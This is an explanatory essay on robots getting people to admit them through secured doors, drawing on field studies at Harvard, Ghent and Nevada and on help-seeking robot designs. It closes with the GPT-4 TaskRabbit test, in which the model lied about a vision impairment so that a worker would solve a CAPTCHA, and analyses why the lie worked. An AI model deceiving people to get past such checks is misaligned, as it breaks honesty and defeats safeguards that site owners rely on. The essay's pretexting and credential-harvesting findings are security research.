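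Some people let the robot in out of curiosity. Many stopped to photograph it or asked it to repeat itself so they could film it, and one woman admitted that she had let it in only to post the video on Snapchat. Groups that stopped tended to laugh and talk about how cool it was. One group that let it in evidently wasn't acting out of courtesy alone, because a member also kicked the robot, apparently to see what would happen. It was programmed to reverse when bumped, and the kicker looked shocked and then laughed.

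The researchers couldn't measure the effect of novelty, because the robot was new to everyone in the sample. They excluded about ten people who had already heard about the study and so knew it was a test. In a longer study, they could have left the robot at the door for a month and observed whether people's responses changed as they got used to it.

The effect of being in a group is harder to explain. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members felt reassured by one another's presence and kept their doubts to themselves. Most groups didn't discuss the decision aloud, which fits this explanation but would also be expected if nobody had any doubts. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that asked passers-by to help it recognise objects, offers some support for the idea that people take their cue from others. One person saw a group looking into the robot's peephole,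 changed course and looked too.

The paper offers diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for acting when other people could act instead, as another possible explanation for the bomb result. Students may have assumed that somebody else would notice a dangerous robot and deal with it, especially in a building with a guard and resident staff. No participant gave this reason. In eight of the 15 trials where someone mentioned a bomb, that person was alone, so they would have had to be counting on the guard or the staff rather than a friend.

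Diffusion of responsibility is also an awkward explanation for why groups let the robot in, because it normally makes people less helpful. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a psychology teaching resource, cites a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in company in 48 of 56 comparisons. The same seems to hold for robots. *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 401 and 616 people, in which the presence of bystanders made participants less willing to help a robot. The second experiment also included a human in need of help, and bystanders had about the same effect there. An earlier report on this line of work, *Helping Robots in the Presence of Bystanders* (Papenmeier, Korbanka and colleagues), describes a scenario close to Harvard's, in which the robot needed someone to open a door.

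Diffusion of responsibility might partly reconcile the findings by explaining why nobody objected when a friend let the robot in, but it doesn't explain why the friend did so. If the students saw a robot in need, being in a group should have made each of them less likely to help it. If they saw a possible intruder, each should have been less likely to challenge it or fetch the guard, but the robot still needed somebody to hold the door.

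The groups at Harvard also consisted of people who had arrived together. According to *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect*, reviews of the research find that bystanders discourage helping more when they are strangers. Friends can agree on what to do with a glance, and one of them may hold the door for a funny robot to amuse the others. The online experiments are limited because participants only imagined the encounter. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on research preprints, adds that many participants may have known about the bystander effect and guessed what the study was for.

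Researchers could test diffusion of responsibility directly by adapting the experiment with children. Five-year-olds helped an adult less when other children nearby could also have helped, but not less when a barrier kept those children from helping. At a dormitory, researchers could compare people whose friends are beside them with people whose friends are watching from behind a locked gate. If the friends behind the gate have just as much effect, diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain it.

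### Later studies

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Harvard study. The technology news site Verdict reports that a robot at an office entrance in Ghent persuaded 40% of staff to hold the door, but the type of robot and the type of building were both different.

The closest follow-up took place in a university library in Nevada. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, recruited students to walk behind a teleoperated delivery robot and drop off a package at each place it stopped. One stop was outside a common room that looked private. When the package had no label, only two of 11 students participating alone took it into the room, while both pairs of friends did (p = 0.076). As the researchers note, this matches the Harvard group effect, but the group result is based on only those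 two pairs.

The results with labelled packages are more informative. When the package carried the name of someone with an office inside, five of seven individuals went in. As with the cookies, a visible purpose made people willing to cross a line they had otherwise respected. The researchers tested the labelled packages in a later week, close to final exams, and the samples are again tiny, but the two studies agree on this point although their robots and requests differed.

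The robot also led some of the students to an emergency exit with a sign saying that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute. Several students didn't realise that the robot, which communicated only by beeping, might need the door opened, so their inaction doesn't show that they were being cautious. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down. In a separate trial at another door, people understood what the robot needed only after it spoke. The Harvard robot asked in plain English, which may have helped it get in as much as the cookies did.

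These students had also agreed to join a study and were following the robot because a researcher had asked them to. Washburn and colleagues point out that agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to the next, so volunteers may be unusually compliant. The main strength of Booth's experiment remains that the people at Harvard had agreed to nothing before the robot spoke to them.

The experiment's age is now a serious weakness. In 2016, a robot delivering cookies was novel enough to film. Ten years later, robots from the company Coco carry Thai food, ice cream and groceries around Washington (WTOP News, *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot*, 2026). A student who sees such robots every day has less reason to let one in for a video but more reason to believe that it is making a delivery. Some people also resent the robots. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old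 Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reports on a retired professor who was willing to risk arrest to protest against the fleet in her neighbourhood. She would probably have refused to let Gaia in, even if it was carrying cookies.

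## A pizza robot that got in and a parcel robot that did not

The people at Harvard had seen signs and an email about strangers following them in. Staff at an office building in Ghent, Belgium, had strict orders to let nobody in. The lower floors are open to the public and house a library. The top floor, behind doors that require a badge, houses a technology incubator and a microelectronics research institute. The staff were also trained to challenge anyone who tried to get in without credentials, according to a talk by one of the researchers, *Ethical/Social Responsibility Issues in Social Robots* (Belpaeme, 2019).

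In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) put a Pepper robot by the secured entrance and had it ask passers-by to hold the door. Pepper is a human-shaped robot on wheels, with arms and large eyes. A hidden operator steered it with a game controller and spoke through it in a disguised voice, so it could say far more than the Harvard robot, which had a short script.

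Of the 20 people who met the robot, eight let it in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. Later the researchers gave it a pizza and put it at the same door around lunchtime. It got in every time, in about a dozen encounters.

The plain robot's 40% isn't directly comparable with Harvard's 19%, which covers only people who were alone. The Ghent paper doesn't separate individuals from groups, and it reports that larger groups were more likely to let the robot in. If we pool the individuals and groups that Booth and colleagues tested, the plain robot got into the dormitory in 13 of 30 trials, or 43%. So there is no sign that employees under orders were stricter than students, though the samples are too small to rule it out.

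Only the four people who challenged the parcel robot followed their training. The eight who walked past also kept it out, but only because it needed someone to hold the door. Nobody challenged the pizza robot. It is much safer to conclude that the pizza persuaded people who would otherwise have walked past to let the robot in than that it stopped even the most careful staff from challenging it. Even if one person in five would challenge any robot, a run of 12 people would include no such person about 7% of the time.

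Chance alone would almost never produce a jump from eight in 20 to 12 in 12 (p < 0.001 on Fisher's exact test). But other conditions changed along with the pizza. The disguised robot always came second, so some staff may already have seen the robot or heard about it from colleagues. People also tend to go to lunch together, so the pizza robot may have met more groups.

### What the pizza changed

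Wolfert and colleagues point out that the pizza gave the robot a clear role and kept its hands busy. Someone who met the plain Pepper might wonder why it was going upstairs and why it couldn't open the door with its free hands. It would still have needed a badge, but few people would think of that in the time it takes to reach a door. Human intruders use the same pretext. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe the typical tailgater as someone who poses as a delivery worker and either asks an employee to hold the door or slips in behind them.

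A robot's role and its full hands probably persuade people in different ways. The role explains why the robot is there, which makes people less suspicious. Full hands make the request ordinary, since most of us learned as children to hold the door for someone carrying something, and refusing looks mean. If politeness played a part in Ghent, it was most likely in how people responded to the full hands.

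The Ghent researchers changed both things at once, but the Harvard results help separate their effects. The Turtlebot had no arms, so it plainly could not open the door with or without the cookie-courier disguise, yet most individuals let it in only with the disguise. Being visibly unable to open a door is apparently not enough, and having a purpose may matter more. The Ghent researchers could have tested this by sending Pepper to the door with an unmarked box in its arms, and then with its hands free and the pizza strapped to its back.

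Neither the robot's role nor its full hands had any bearing on whether it was allowed in. The pizza suggested that somebody upstairs had ordered lunch, but that person could have collected it on the public floors without anyone breaking the rule. Anyone could also get the same box by buying a pizza. According to *Social exposure* (2019), a press release from Kaspersky, the security company that worked with Ghent on the project, the box came from a well-known international takeaway brand.

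### The door with the alarm

The delivery robot in Nevada also had an obvious job, but none of the students following it through the library opened the emergency exit where it stopped. The table compares the two studies, with the same kind of interval as for the Harvard results.

| Situation | How the robot communicated | What it carried | People went along | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent, badge door | Asked aloud | Nothing | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
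| Ghent, badge door | Asked aloud | Pizza | About 12 of 12 | 76–100% |
| Nevada, private-looking room, individuals | Beeped | Parcels without names | 2 of 11 | 5–48% |
| Nevada, private-looking room, individuals | Beeped or gave spoken delivery instructions | Parcels with names | 5 of 7 | 36–92% |
| Nevada, alarmed exit, individuals and pairs | Beeped, waited or nudged the door | Parcels without names | 0 of 14 | 0–22% |

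The exit was never locked, but the alarm was real. Library workers set it off several times by going through without swiping a badge.

One student explained leaving the parcel on the floor by comparing the robot to a courier: "An Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door." The robot's delivery role in Ghent gave people a reason to open the door, because the pizza had to get upstairs, while a similar role in Nevada suggested the easy alternative of putting the parcel down and leaving. An apparent purpose probably helps an intruder only when the job seems to require going through the door.

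The robot also never asked anyone to open the exit. Some participants who waited there with it said they had expected a signal to open the door but weren't sure. In two trials, somebody came through from the other side, and the experimenter immediately drove the robot back to the start. The participants noticed the coincidence and wondered whether the robot had wanted the door open all along.

These people sound more puzzled than cautious, and some of them might well have opened the door if the robot had asked. A spoken request had cleared up the same confusion at another door. Many people will do odd things for a robot, but they have to understand the request. Washburn and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in a home, in which 27 of 40 volunteers poured orange juice on a plant after a robot told them to.

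This makes it hard to tell how much the warning sign mattered. It may have been more effective than the signs at Harvard because it warned of an immediate, embarrassing noise, whereas nothing happened to Harvard students who let in the robot. But nobody tested the sign against a spoken request. No successes in fourteen trials is also compatible with a true success rate of about one in five, roughly the rate at which individuals at Harvard let in the plain robot. A useful experiment would have the robot stop at the alarmed door with a named parcel and ask someone to open the door.

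Speech may also make people less likely to notice a warning in the first place. On another route, the robot stopped in a computer lab beside a similar emergency exit, and the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had seen the exit. Participants had noticed it in six of the 14 trials where the robot only beeped, and in none of the six where it spoke. One pair left their parcel against the exit door without reporting that they had noticed it. Washburn and colleagues attribute this to selective attention, in which people who concentrate on one thing miss others in plain view. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but if it is real, speech helps the robot in two ways, because people understand its request and overlook the sign.

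### A name on the parcel

The private-looking room in Nevada had no lock and no sign, and its door stood open. Students who stayed out described it as "eerie" and worried it might be off limits. One student went in, saw someone there and quickly backed out. Once the parcels carried the names of people with offices, some students walked right through the room and handed their parcels to a worker at his desk.

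A name is better evidence than a pizza box, because a student could compare the name on the parcel with the office's nameplate, and people can usually accept parcels in their own offices. But anyone could have written the name on the label. The student also went in while the robot stayed in the corridor, so a robot can get a person to enter a room for it without going in itself.

The effect of the names is less certain than the rates of two of 11 without names and five of seven with them suggest. Washburn and colleagues left out anyone who followed the robot but delivered nothing, which removed two people from the week without names and eight from the week with them. If we count all ten as having stayed out of the room, the rates become two of 13 and five of 15, and chance could easily explain the gap.

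Leaving out people who wouldn't put a parcel on a public help desk is defensible, since they weren't reacting to a private room. But this removed more than half of the people in the second week from the comparison, and the rest may have been unusually willing to follow instructions. The talking robot did no better than the beeping one here. With named parcels, two of three people went in when it spoke and three of four when it beeped.

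### Five conversations and four USB sticks

The Ghent researchers also tried to get personal details out of people. Five participants thought they were judging how well Pepper could converse in Dutch. The researcher made an excuse and left, and the hidden operator started chatting through the robot. In one conversation, the robot said that it would love to cycle but had no legs, then asked whether the participant had a car, and whether it was their first. Within a few lines it had the make of the first car, a date of birth and a place of birth. (The date must contain a misprint, since it would mean that the participant got the car for an eighteenth birthday before being born.)

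Websites often accept such details as proof of identity when someone resets a password, so they are credentials, even if people may not think of them that way. The operator obtained about one a minute. Mercuri (2022), in *Social Engineering and Human-Robot Interactions’ Risks*, reports that people interviewed afterwards often thought of the robot as a closed system that would not pass on what they told it. That is overtrust more than politeness, although someone enjoying a chat may also find it rude to question why a robot is asking about their first car.

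For the last task, the researchers recruited four people in a public library and told them the robot trained cleaners for office work. Its list of chores included plugging a stray USB stick into a laptop, which can infect the computer, and opening a sealed envelope to show the robot its contents. All four plugged in the stick, and three opened the envelope.

Wolfert and colleagues urge caution about this result because there were so few participants and people may have been obeying the experimenter, with the robot as a go-between. Both points are fair, since even four out of four is compatible with a true rate of only about half, and the volunteers had come to practise a list of chores that included plugging in the stick. Yet Wolfert and colleagues conclude more boldly that the three studies and earlier research together "demonstrate that trust in social robots is real".

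Other accounts of the project leave out both the caution and the group sizes. In a release five months before the paper, Kaspersky put the total at "around 50 participants", although the groups in the paper add up to about 41. It also said the robot had obtained personal information from "all but one participant", without mentioning that this group had only five. The news site Verdict repeated the phrase the same day. Mercuri repeated it three years later, again without sample sizes. That account credited the experiments to Kaspersky's researchers and left out the pizza, which had produced the project's largest effect.

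*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of the security of humanoid robots, lists 39 kinds of attack in a table of empirical findings. One row reports that Pepper "convinced all participants to insert unknown USB devices", which is accurate but omits that there were only four participants. The same row reports that Pepper could get into secure areas, without mentioning that 12 out of 20 people didn't let it in. The survey's scoring method requires an estimate of how likely each attack is, and anyone who based that estimate on this row could easily set it too high.

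## Robots designed to ask for doors, lifts and a push

The researchers at Harvard and in Ghent sent robots to doors to find out who would let them in. Other robots ask for help at doors because they can't open them. A wheeled robot without arms can't turn a handle or press a lift button, and engineers often find it cheaper to have the robot ask a passer-by than to give it arms.

Someone who helps such a robot may be giving it physical help, permission to enter, or both. A mail robot working for the building's owner already has permission and only needs someone to open the door. The Harvard robot needed both and asked for them in one five-word request. Engineers have thought a lot about how robots can get physical help, but their designs mostly assume permission.

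### Planning whom to ask

At Carnegie Mellon University, robots called CoBots carried messages and objects around an office building. They found their own way but had no arms. To take the lift, a CoBot asked someone to press the call button and hold the doors while it drove in. It then asked them to press the button for its floor and hold the doors again on arrival.

*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) reports that a robot needing help with the lift often found nobody there, because someone came by only every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another. The robot could wait or fetch someone from an office, which was usually faster but interrupted that person's work. In a survey of 50 people, most wanted the robot to look for help at the lift first. Most were also willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would have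 come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness depended on how recently and how often the robot had asked them before.

So the robot first waits at the lift for a limited time. Rosenthal and Veloso set the limit by analogy with a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. A good strategy for the skier is to rent skis until the rent adds up to the price of a pair, and then buy, because this never costs more than twice the best possible choice. For the robot, waiting is like renting and fetching someone is like buying.

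If nobody helps in time, the robot estimates what it would cost to ask at each office and picks the cheapest. In simplified notation, the expected cost of an office is

*T* + *a* × [*A* + *w* × (*H* + *p* × *U* + (1 − *e*) × *F*) + (1 − *w*) × *R*] + (1 − *a*) × *R*

Here *T* is the penalty for driving to the office, and *a* is the probability that someone is in. *A* is the penalty for asking, which is higher for busy people, and the person agrees with probability *w*. *H* is the penalty for their walk to the lift. With probability *p* they find someone else there who could have helped, and *U* is the penalty for having bothered the person who was asked unnecessarily. They manage the task with probability *e*, and *F* is the penalty if they don't. *R* is the penalty for having to try elsewhere, which the robot treats as fixed because calculating it exactly would take too long.

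Suppose one office is 20 seconds away and its occupant agrees 30% of the time, while another is 60 seconds away and its occupant agrees 90% of the time. Both people are in, asking takes 10 seconds, trying elsewhere if the person refuses takes 200, and we ignore everything that happens after a yes. The expected time is 20 + 10 + 0.7 × 200 = 170 seconds for the nearer office and 60 + 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 90 seconds for the further one, so the robot drives past the first office to reach the second.

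The formula has no term for whether the person has the right to grant the robot's request. That hardly matters for a lift that anyone in the building can call. At a locked door, though, the same planner would learn to look for the people most likely to say yes, because the robot estimates *w* partly from past experience. Those may well be the people who pay the least attention to the building's rules. The robot would then choose whom to approach much as a con artist does, though nobody had designed it to get past security.

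Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues later tried to predict more closely how willing office workers are to help a robot. Their model, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, takes into account how busy the workers are and how often the robot asks. The aim is to avoid annoying people, but a more accurate model would also make it easier to find someone who will give in and open a locked door.

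The CoBot trial also gives a rough idea of how much novelty matters, which Booth and colleagues couldn't measure at Harvard. In the first phase, the robot waited at the lift for help. It completed 66 tasks between floors and waited an average of one minute, far less than the lift's normal traffic would suggest, because curious people were following it around. By the second phase, when the robot used the full planner, the novelty had worn off, and it waited an average of 190 seconds before setting off for an office. The two waits aren't strictly comparable, since the new planner set its own limit on waiting, but Rosenthal and Veloso also attribute the change to fading interest.

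### A routine for closed doors

FRAME, a German research project that ran from 2017 to 2020, built a robot to carry mail between secretaries' offices, with a factory and a clinic to follow. The CoBot project had concentrated on planning where and when to look for help. FRAME worked on the encounter itself, with helpers who had received no instructions. Liebner, Scheidig and Gross, in *Now I need help!*, describe what the robot does at a door:

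1. It checks for doors in the next five metres of its route and uses a laser scan to tell whether each is open wide enough.
2. If a door isn't, the robot drives to a waiting place beside it, where it can watch both the door and the people nearby.
3. It senses people from about ten metres away and favours those walking towards it, who are probably more willing to help.
4. When someone is three metres away, it says, "Could you help me to pass the door, please?" and blinks the lights on its head.
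5. If the person comes over, it repeats the request and asks them to touch its screen to confirm.
6. Once the door is open wide enough, it announces that it is starting to drive, thanks the helper as it crosses the threshold, and keeps going.

If the helper leaves too early, the robot goes back to waiting for the next person. The helper has more to do at a lift, and has to call it, keep the doors open and press the button for the robot's floor. If anyone steps into the lift before the robot, the robot stops and asks them to get out.

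In January 2019, the researchers tested the routine on 20 people who had received no instructions about the robot, half at a door and half at a lift. Helping took an average of 27 seconds at the door and 92 seconds for a lift ride. The helpers stood only about a metre from the robot, but none felt uncomfortable.

The results show that ordinary people can follow the robot's instructions, but not how many would stop to help on their way to a meeting. The researchers had sent each person to a secretary's office by a route that passed the waiting robot, so these people were already doing something for the researchers, like the volunteers who followed the parcel robot in Nevada. Liebner and colleagues left out measures such as waiting time because they made no sense in this set-up. In later tests, they also noticed that people at a technical university like to probe the robot's limits, while people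 elsewhere may be readier to follow its instructions.

The touch on the screen is a good idea because it turns a vague gesture into an explicit yes, so nobody admits the robot just by standing near an open door. But the touch confirms only that the person is willing. The routine doesn't check whether the helper is allowed to admit the robot, or whether the robot should be going through that door. The software can classify a door as open enough, not open enough or hidden from view, but not as off limits.

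A robot's request for help may do no harm in an office building whose owner wants the mail delivered, because the helper provides only physical help. A clinic is riskier, because a closed door might lead to a medicine store and the person who touches the screen might be a visitor. The engineers already mark every door by hand on the robot's map, so they could also mark which ones the owner has approved. Asking the helper for approval instead would be a much weaker safeguard, since a touch on a screen doesn't identify anyone.

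### What polite wording adds

FRAME's robot says please and thank you because its designers expect good manners to work. Designers of such requests often rely on the theory of "face", which also explains why refusing is awkward. The theory distinguishes a bare request ("Open the door") from softer ones. Positive politeness makes the listener feel good, perhaps by mentioning that the robot is carrying their post. Negative politeness plays down the imposition, as in "Would you mind?" An indirect request only mentions the problem and leaves the listener to offer help.

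The best-known study of these strategies is Srinivasan and Takayama's *Help Me Please* (2016). In an online survey, they varied the wording of a robot's request, the size of the favour, and the robot's familiarity and status. Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil write in *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* that positive politeness worked best in this study. They then tested different wordings on passers-by.

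The robot was a NAO, a small humanoid too short to reach the handle. It stood by a public door at the Florida Institute of Technology, pointed at the door and asked 45 people for help. When it asked, "Can you open the door, please?", eight of 15 people did. Seven of 15 helped when it took a friendlier approach ("You seem taller than me!"), and four of 15 helped when it only complained that it couldn't reach the door and that the door was in its way.

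The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The researchers also tested each wording on a different day, and the polite one in the morning rather than around lunchtime. If the indirect request really did worse, rudeness probably wasn't the reason, because 87% of the people who heard it rated it polite. Only 66% found it clear, compared with 80% for the polite request and 94% for the friendly one. Some people may not have realised that the robot was asking them for anything, as happened with the beeping robot in Nevada. None of the three versions was rude, so the experiment can't show how much politeness itself contributed.

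Alarifi and colleagues found a much clearer difference when they asked people whether the robot should have said more about what it could do or was about to do. Among those who had refused to help, 73% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had helped (p = 0.002). One person wanted to know whether the robot would really go in if they opened the door. People answered after deciding, so some may have been looking for an excuse. Still, the result fits the evidence from Harvard, where people who couldn't work out what the plain robot was for tended to leave it outside.

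Polite wording has a more reliable effect on what people say they would do. Westhoven and van der Grinten (2020), in *Communicating Robotic Help Requests*, showed 139 people videos of the FRAME robot's head asking for help. People were willing to give it more time when it said, "It would be very nice if you could help me", than when it said, "Please help me". The blunter request still included "please", so the study compared two degrees of politeness.

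The colour of the robot's lights seemed to matter about as much as its wording. With the other features at their neutral settings, switching from polite to direct wording lowered the willingness score by an estimated 0.63 points, while adding a steady green light raised it by 0.89. The estimate for the light is much less certain, because each lighting group had only about 20 people. A potential helper can't learn from either feature where the robot is allowed to go.

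A spoken request can also seem rude however well the designer phrases it, because stopping someone on their way somewhere is already an imposition. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared spoken, emotional and playful requests in a virtual-reality experiment with 24 people. According to *Peek into the `White-Box'*, which builds on that work, people found the spoken request impolite.

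### A face on the screen

A human face had a much larger effect than any wording. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) drove a robot around two university buildings and had it ask people for directions. The robot was a screen on wheels with a basket of things to deliver, and a person always controlled it. In one version, the screen showed the operator's face. In the other, the screen showed a sound wave and the robot spoke in a robotic voice, so that it seemed autonomous.

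| Study | Request | People who helped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarifi and colleagues | Open a door, polite wording | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Open a door, friendly wording | 7 of 15 | 25–70% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Open a door, indirect wording | 4 of 15 | 11–52% |
| Liang and colleagues | Directions, robot seemed autonomous | 34 of 151 | 17–30% |
| Liang and colleagues | Directions, operator's face visible | 34 of 51 | 53–78% |

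The counts leave out people who gave directions but didn't agree to take part in the study, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The seemingly autonomous robot had a black screen whenever it was silent, which may have put people off. Even so, a gap of 44 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and politeness is a natural explanation, since it is harder to snub a person who is looking at you than a machine.

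At Harvard, by contrast, people who believed that someone was controlling the robot did not help it significantly more often. People may feel much less pressure from an operator they only suspect than from one they can see. But seeing a face also lets people tell that a real person is lost and judge whether that person seems honest, so some of the extra help may have come from trust or sympathy.

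An earlier experiment by Srinivasan and Takayama seems to show the opposite, since people helped a robot faster when they thought it was autonomous than when they thought a person was operating it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the task or the type of robot explains the difference. The two results may not conflict, though, because one is about how quickly people helped and the other is about how many did.

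Most of the people who refused did so politely, with a "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" lets a person avoid giving directions without seeming unwilling. A resident standing at a door with a badge in hand can't use that excuse, so robots that ask for doors may get more help than these figures suggest. The harshest refusal came from someone who swore and told the "evil robot" to die, even after looking at the operator's face on the screen.

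A building's owner has more reason to worry about the people who did more than the robot asked, because a robot that only asks for directions can apparently be offered access too. When the operator's face was visible, 26% of those who gave directions did more, such as offering to walk the robot to its destination or open doors for it. Only 3% did so when the robot seemed autonomous. With 34 encounters in each version, that is about nine encounters compared with one (p = 0.01).

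### People who step aside

Robots on the street have a harder time getting attention. In the Sydney study behind *Peek into the `White-Box'*, a robot marked "on delivery" stopped in front of a puddle as if unsure whether to go on. Without speaking, it flipped open a pair of lenses, and anyone curious enough to bend down and look could read what the trouble was. The researchers later added a waving flag and then a beep.

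People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Multiplying the researchers' estimates of foot traffic by the hours at each location gives about 13,000 passersby, or roughly 450 for each time someone helped. The figure is crude because the estimates come from 15 minutes of video per location and the robot wasn't stuck the whole time. It also doesn't show how often people refused to help, because most never noticed the robot.

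The researchers interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot and left. Nine hadn't realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in difficulty but didn't step in, mostly because they thought the robot was someone else's property or that helping it was the staff's job. One "thought it would just be rude to touch it". Good manners worked against the robot here, because these people respected its owner's rights even though helping would have taken a few seconds and broken no rule.

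Robots in regular service get a lot of help without asking for it. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed about 12 hours of deliveries in Milton Keynes and Northampton, two English towns where Starship runs knee-high delivery robots. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited to put down a traffic cone until a robot had passed. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Someone interrupted their walk to press a pedestrian crossing button for a robot. A window cleaner stopped work to make room, told the robot to hurry up when it was slow, and gave it a little kick.

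Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied robots stuck in snow in Tallinn, where Starship also operates. Passers-by helped them with a gentle push. Researchers disagree about how to view such help, which can be a friendly act that people enjoy but is also unpaid work for a delivery company.

Pelikan and colleagues describe people on the street as granting passage to the robots, and they warn that accommodating a robot doesn't mean accepting it. The window cleaner was making the best of a machine that had arrived mid-job. This distinction matters little for access on a pavement, where people who step aside give up only their own space, but the same reflex in a doorway could let a robot into a building. Someone who is holding a door for a friend and steps back to avoid a collision may admit the robot without deciding to, which falls somewhere between piggybacking and tailgating.

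Some robots ask people to move. Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots in crowded parts of Seoul. The robots cleared a path by playing a car horn sound or a polite female voice saying the words in the title. The disguised robot at Harvard used almost the same line to get into a dormitory. In Seoul the line is true, so people who hear it every day have good reason to believe it. That makes it more useful to anyone who wants to send a robot somewhere it isn't allowed, because playing a recording of the same words is easy.

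### Giving the robot its own credential

Starship's robots in England avoid doors by delivering to a public spot outside. The customer comes out, unlocks the lid with a phone app, takes the order and confirms receipt in the app, and the lid locks again. The lid has better access control than many front doors because it opens for a particular customer, for one order, at the time of delivery, and the company that owns the robot has authorised this in advance.

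A robot that has to go indoors could use a similar credential for doors and lifts. FRAME's engineers cite an earlier project with two guide robots, Konrad and Suse, as a demonstration of how to upgrade doors, lifts and robots to work together. But Liebner and colleagues call such upgrades "barely practicable" because of the time and cost. Horst-Michael Gross worked on both projects, so the judgement draws on experience, but the team also had an alternative to promote. Some hotels have used delivery robots that call lifts over a wireless link since the mid-2010s, so the costs have evidently been acceptable there.

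A credential gives more protection when the owner defines it narrowly. The owner could give the robot that carries printer toner a credential that works only for that robot, only on the goods entrance, the lift to the third floor and the print room, and only between nine and ten on Tuesday. If the robot turned up on Sunday, the doors would stay shut and nobody would have to be rude to it. A permanent master credential would be more convenient for the robot's operator, but it would recreate the problem of the cleaner's master key.

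Giving the robot its own credential would also make logs more useful, because they would list the robot separately rather than under a resident's badge. The owner could also cancel its access without affecting anyone else's. The logs should identify the robot's task and any remote operator as well.

An electronic lock can release a door but can't push it open, and fitting a motor to every door is expensive. A robot could instead present its credential to the lock and then ask a passer-by to pull the handle, as FRAME's robot does now. The passer-by would only be helping to open the door, because the permission would come from the owner. If the lock stayed shut, the passer-by would have a clear sign that something was wrong.

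They could still use their own badge to be helpful, and the robot would get in unless its designers had made it decline the offer. A person could also follow the robot through a door opened with the robot's credential, and a robot that doesn't look behind it would be even less likely to object than an airport worker.

Public regulation of these robots has so far focused on streets. In 2025, Stockholm became the first Swedish city with a fleet of delivery robots that operate without staff walking beside them. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, explain that the operator needs approval from the national transport agency, which examines traffic safety, and from the city, which is responsible for local roads. Neither approval gives a robot the right to enter a private lobby. The rules are poorly suited to the robots even outdoors,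 because Sweden classes them as motorised equipment, a category that includes motorbikes. The city therefore couldn't use that classification to keep robots out of narrow streets without banning motorbikes there too.

The Urban Robotics Foundation, a non-commercial organisation, is developing ISO 4448, an international standard for "public-area mobile robots", meaning robots that work where the public may encounter them. The foundation is also a partner in the Stockholm project. The project's partners see a need for a new legal category that covers such robots both indoors and outdoors, and for machine-readable regulations.

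Machine-readable rules could help at the apartment building where the owner wants couriers to use the lockers on the street, because a robot could check the rule before setting out and stay away from the door. But Pelikan and colleagues' list of challenges for Stockholm, which range from liability for collisions to competition for pavement space, doesn't include who may let a robot into a building. Owners who want to control access will have to arrange it with each robot's operator.

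## Software that asks a stranger for a favour

Software agents also run into barriers they need a person's help to get past. A common one is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, which often involves picking out certain pictures. In an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4, made public in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve CAPTCHAs for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

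Most people know the story from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers it in a few lines and ends with the worker supplying the answer. ARC Evals, the team that ran the test and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, later published most of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much people helped the model.

| Stage | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
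| Setting the task | Nothing | Told it to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card |
| Using the websites | Wrote commands | A researcher did the typing and clicking, and was forgiving when a command was unclear |
| Hiring | Wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker | The worker opened the account |
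| Meeting a CAPTCHA at the new account's login page | Planned to hand it to another copy of itself | A researcher replaced this plan with a note that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs |
| Asking for more help | Wrote to the worker and sent a screenshot | The worker solved it |
| Answering "are you a robot?" | Decided to hide the fact and made up the impairment | Nothing |

The model came up with the lie itself, but a researcher suggested going back to the worker. The plan also failed, because the website presented another CAPTCHA after the one in the screenshot, and that CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned with the worker's answer. OpenAI's account leaves out the hint, the researcher at the keyboard and the failure, though it states that the model was ineffective at the larger goal of copying itself and acquiring resources.

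### Why the excuse was a good one

The worker's question was a security check, even though it came with a laughing emoji. A plain "no" would have left the worker wondering why a person who could use TaskRabbit couldn't pick out a few pictures. The claimed impairment explained that. It also meant the worker was now deciding whether to help someone with poor eyesight, rather than whether the customer was a visitor the website wanted to keep out. Any further check would have meant asking a stranger to prove a disability.

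The excuse was also close to the truth, since this version of the model couldn't process images. CAPTCHAs shut out some people with poor sight, which is why many websites offer an audio version. Suggesting that version would have been considerate and would have left the website's test intact.

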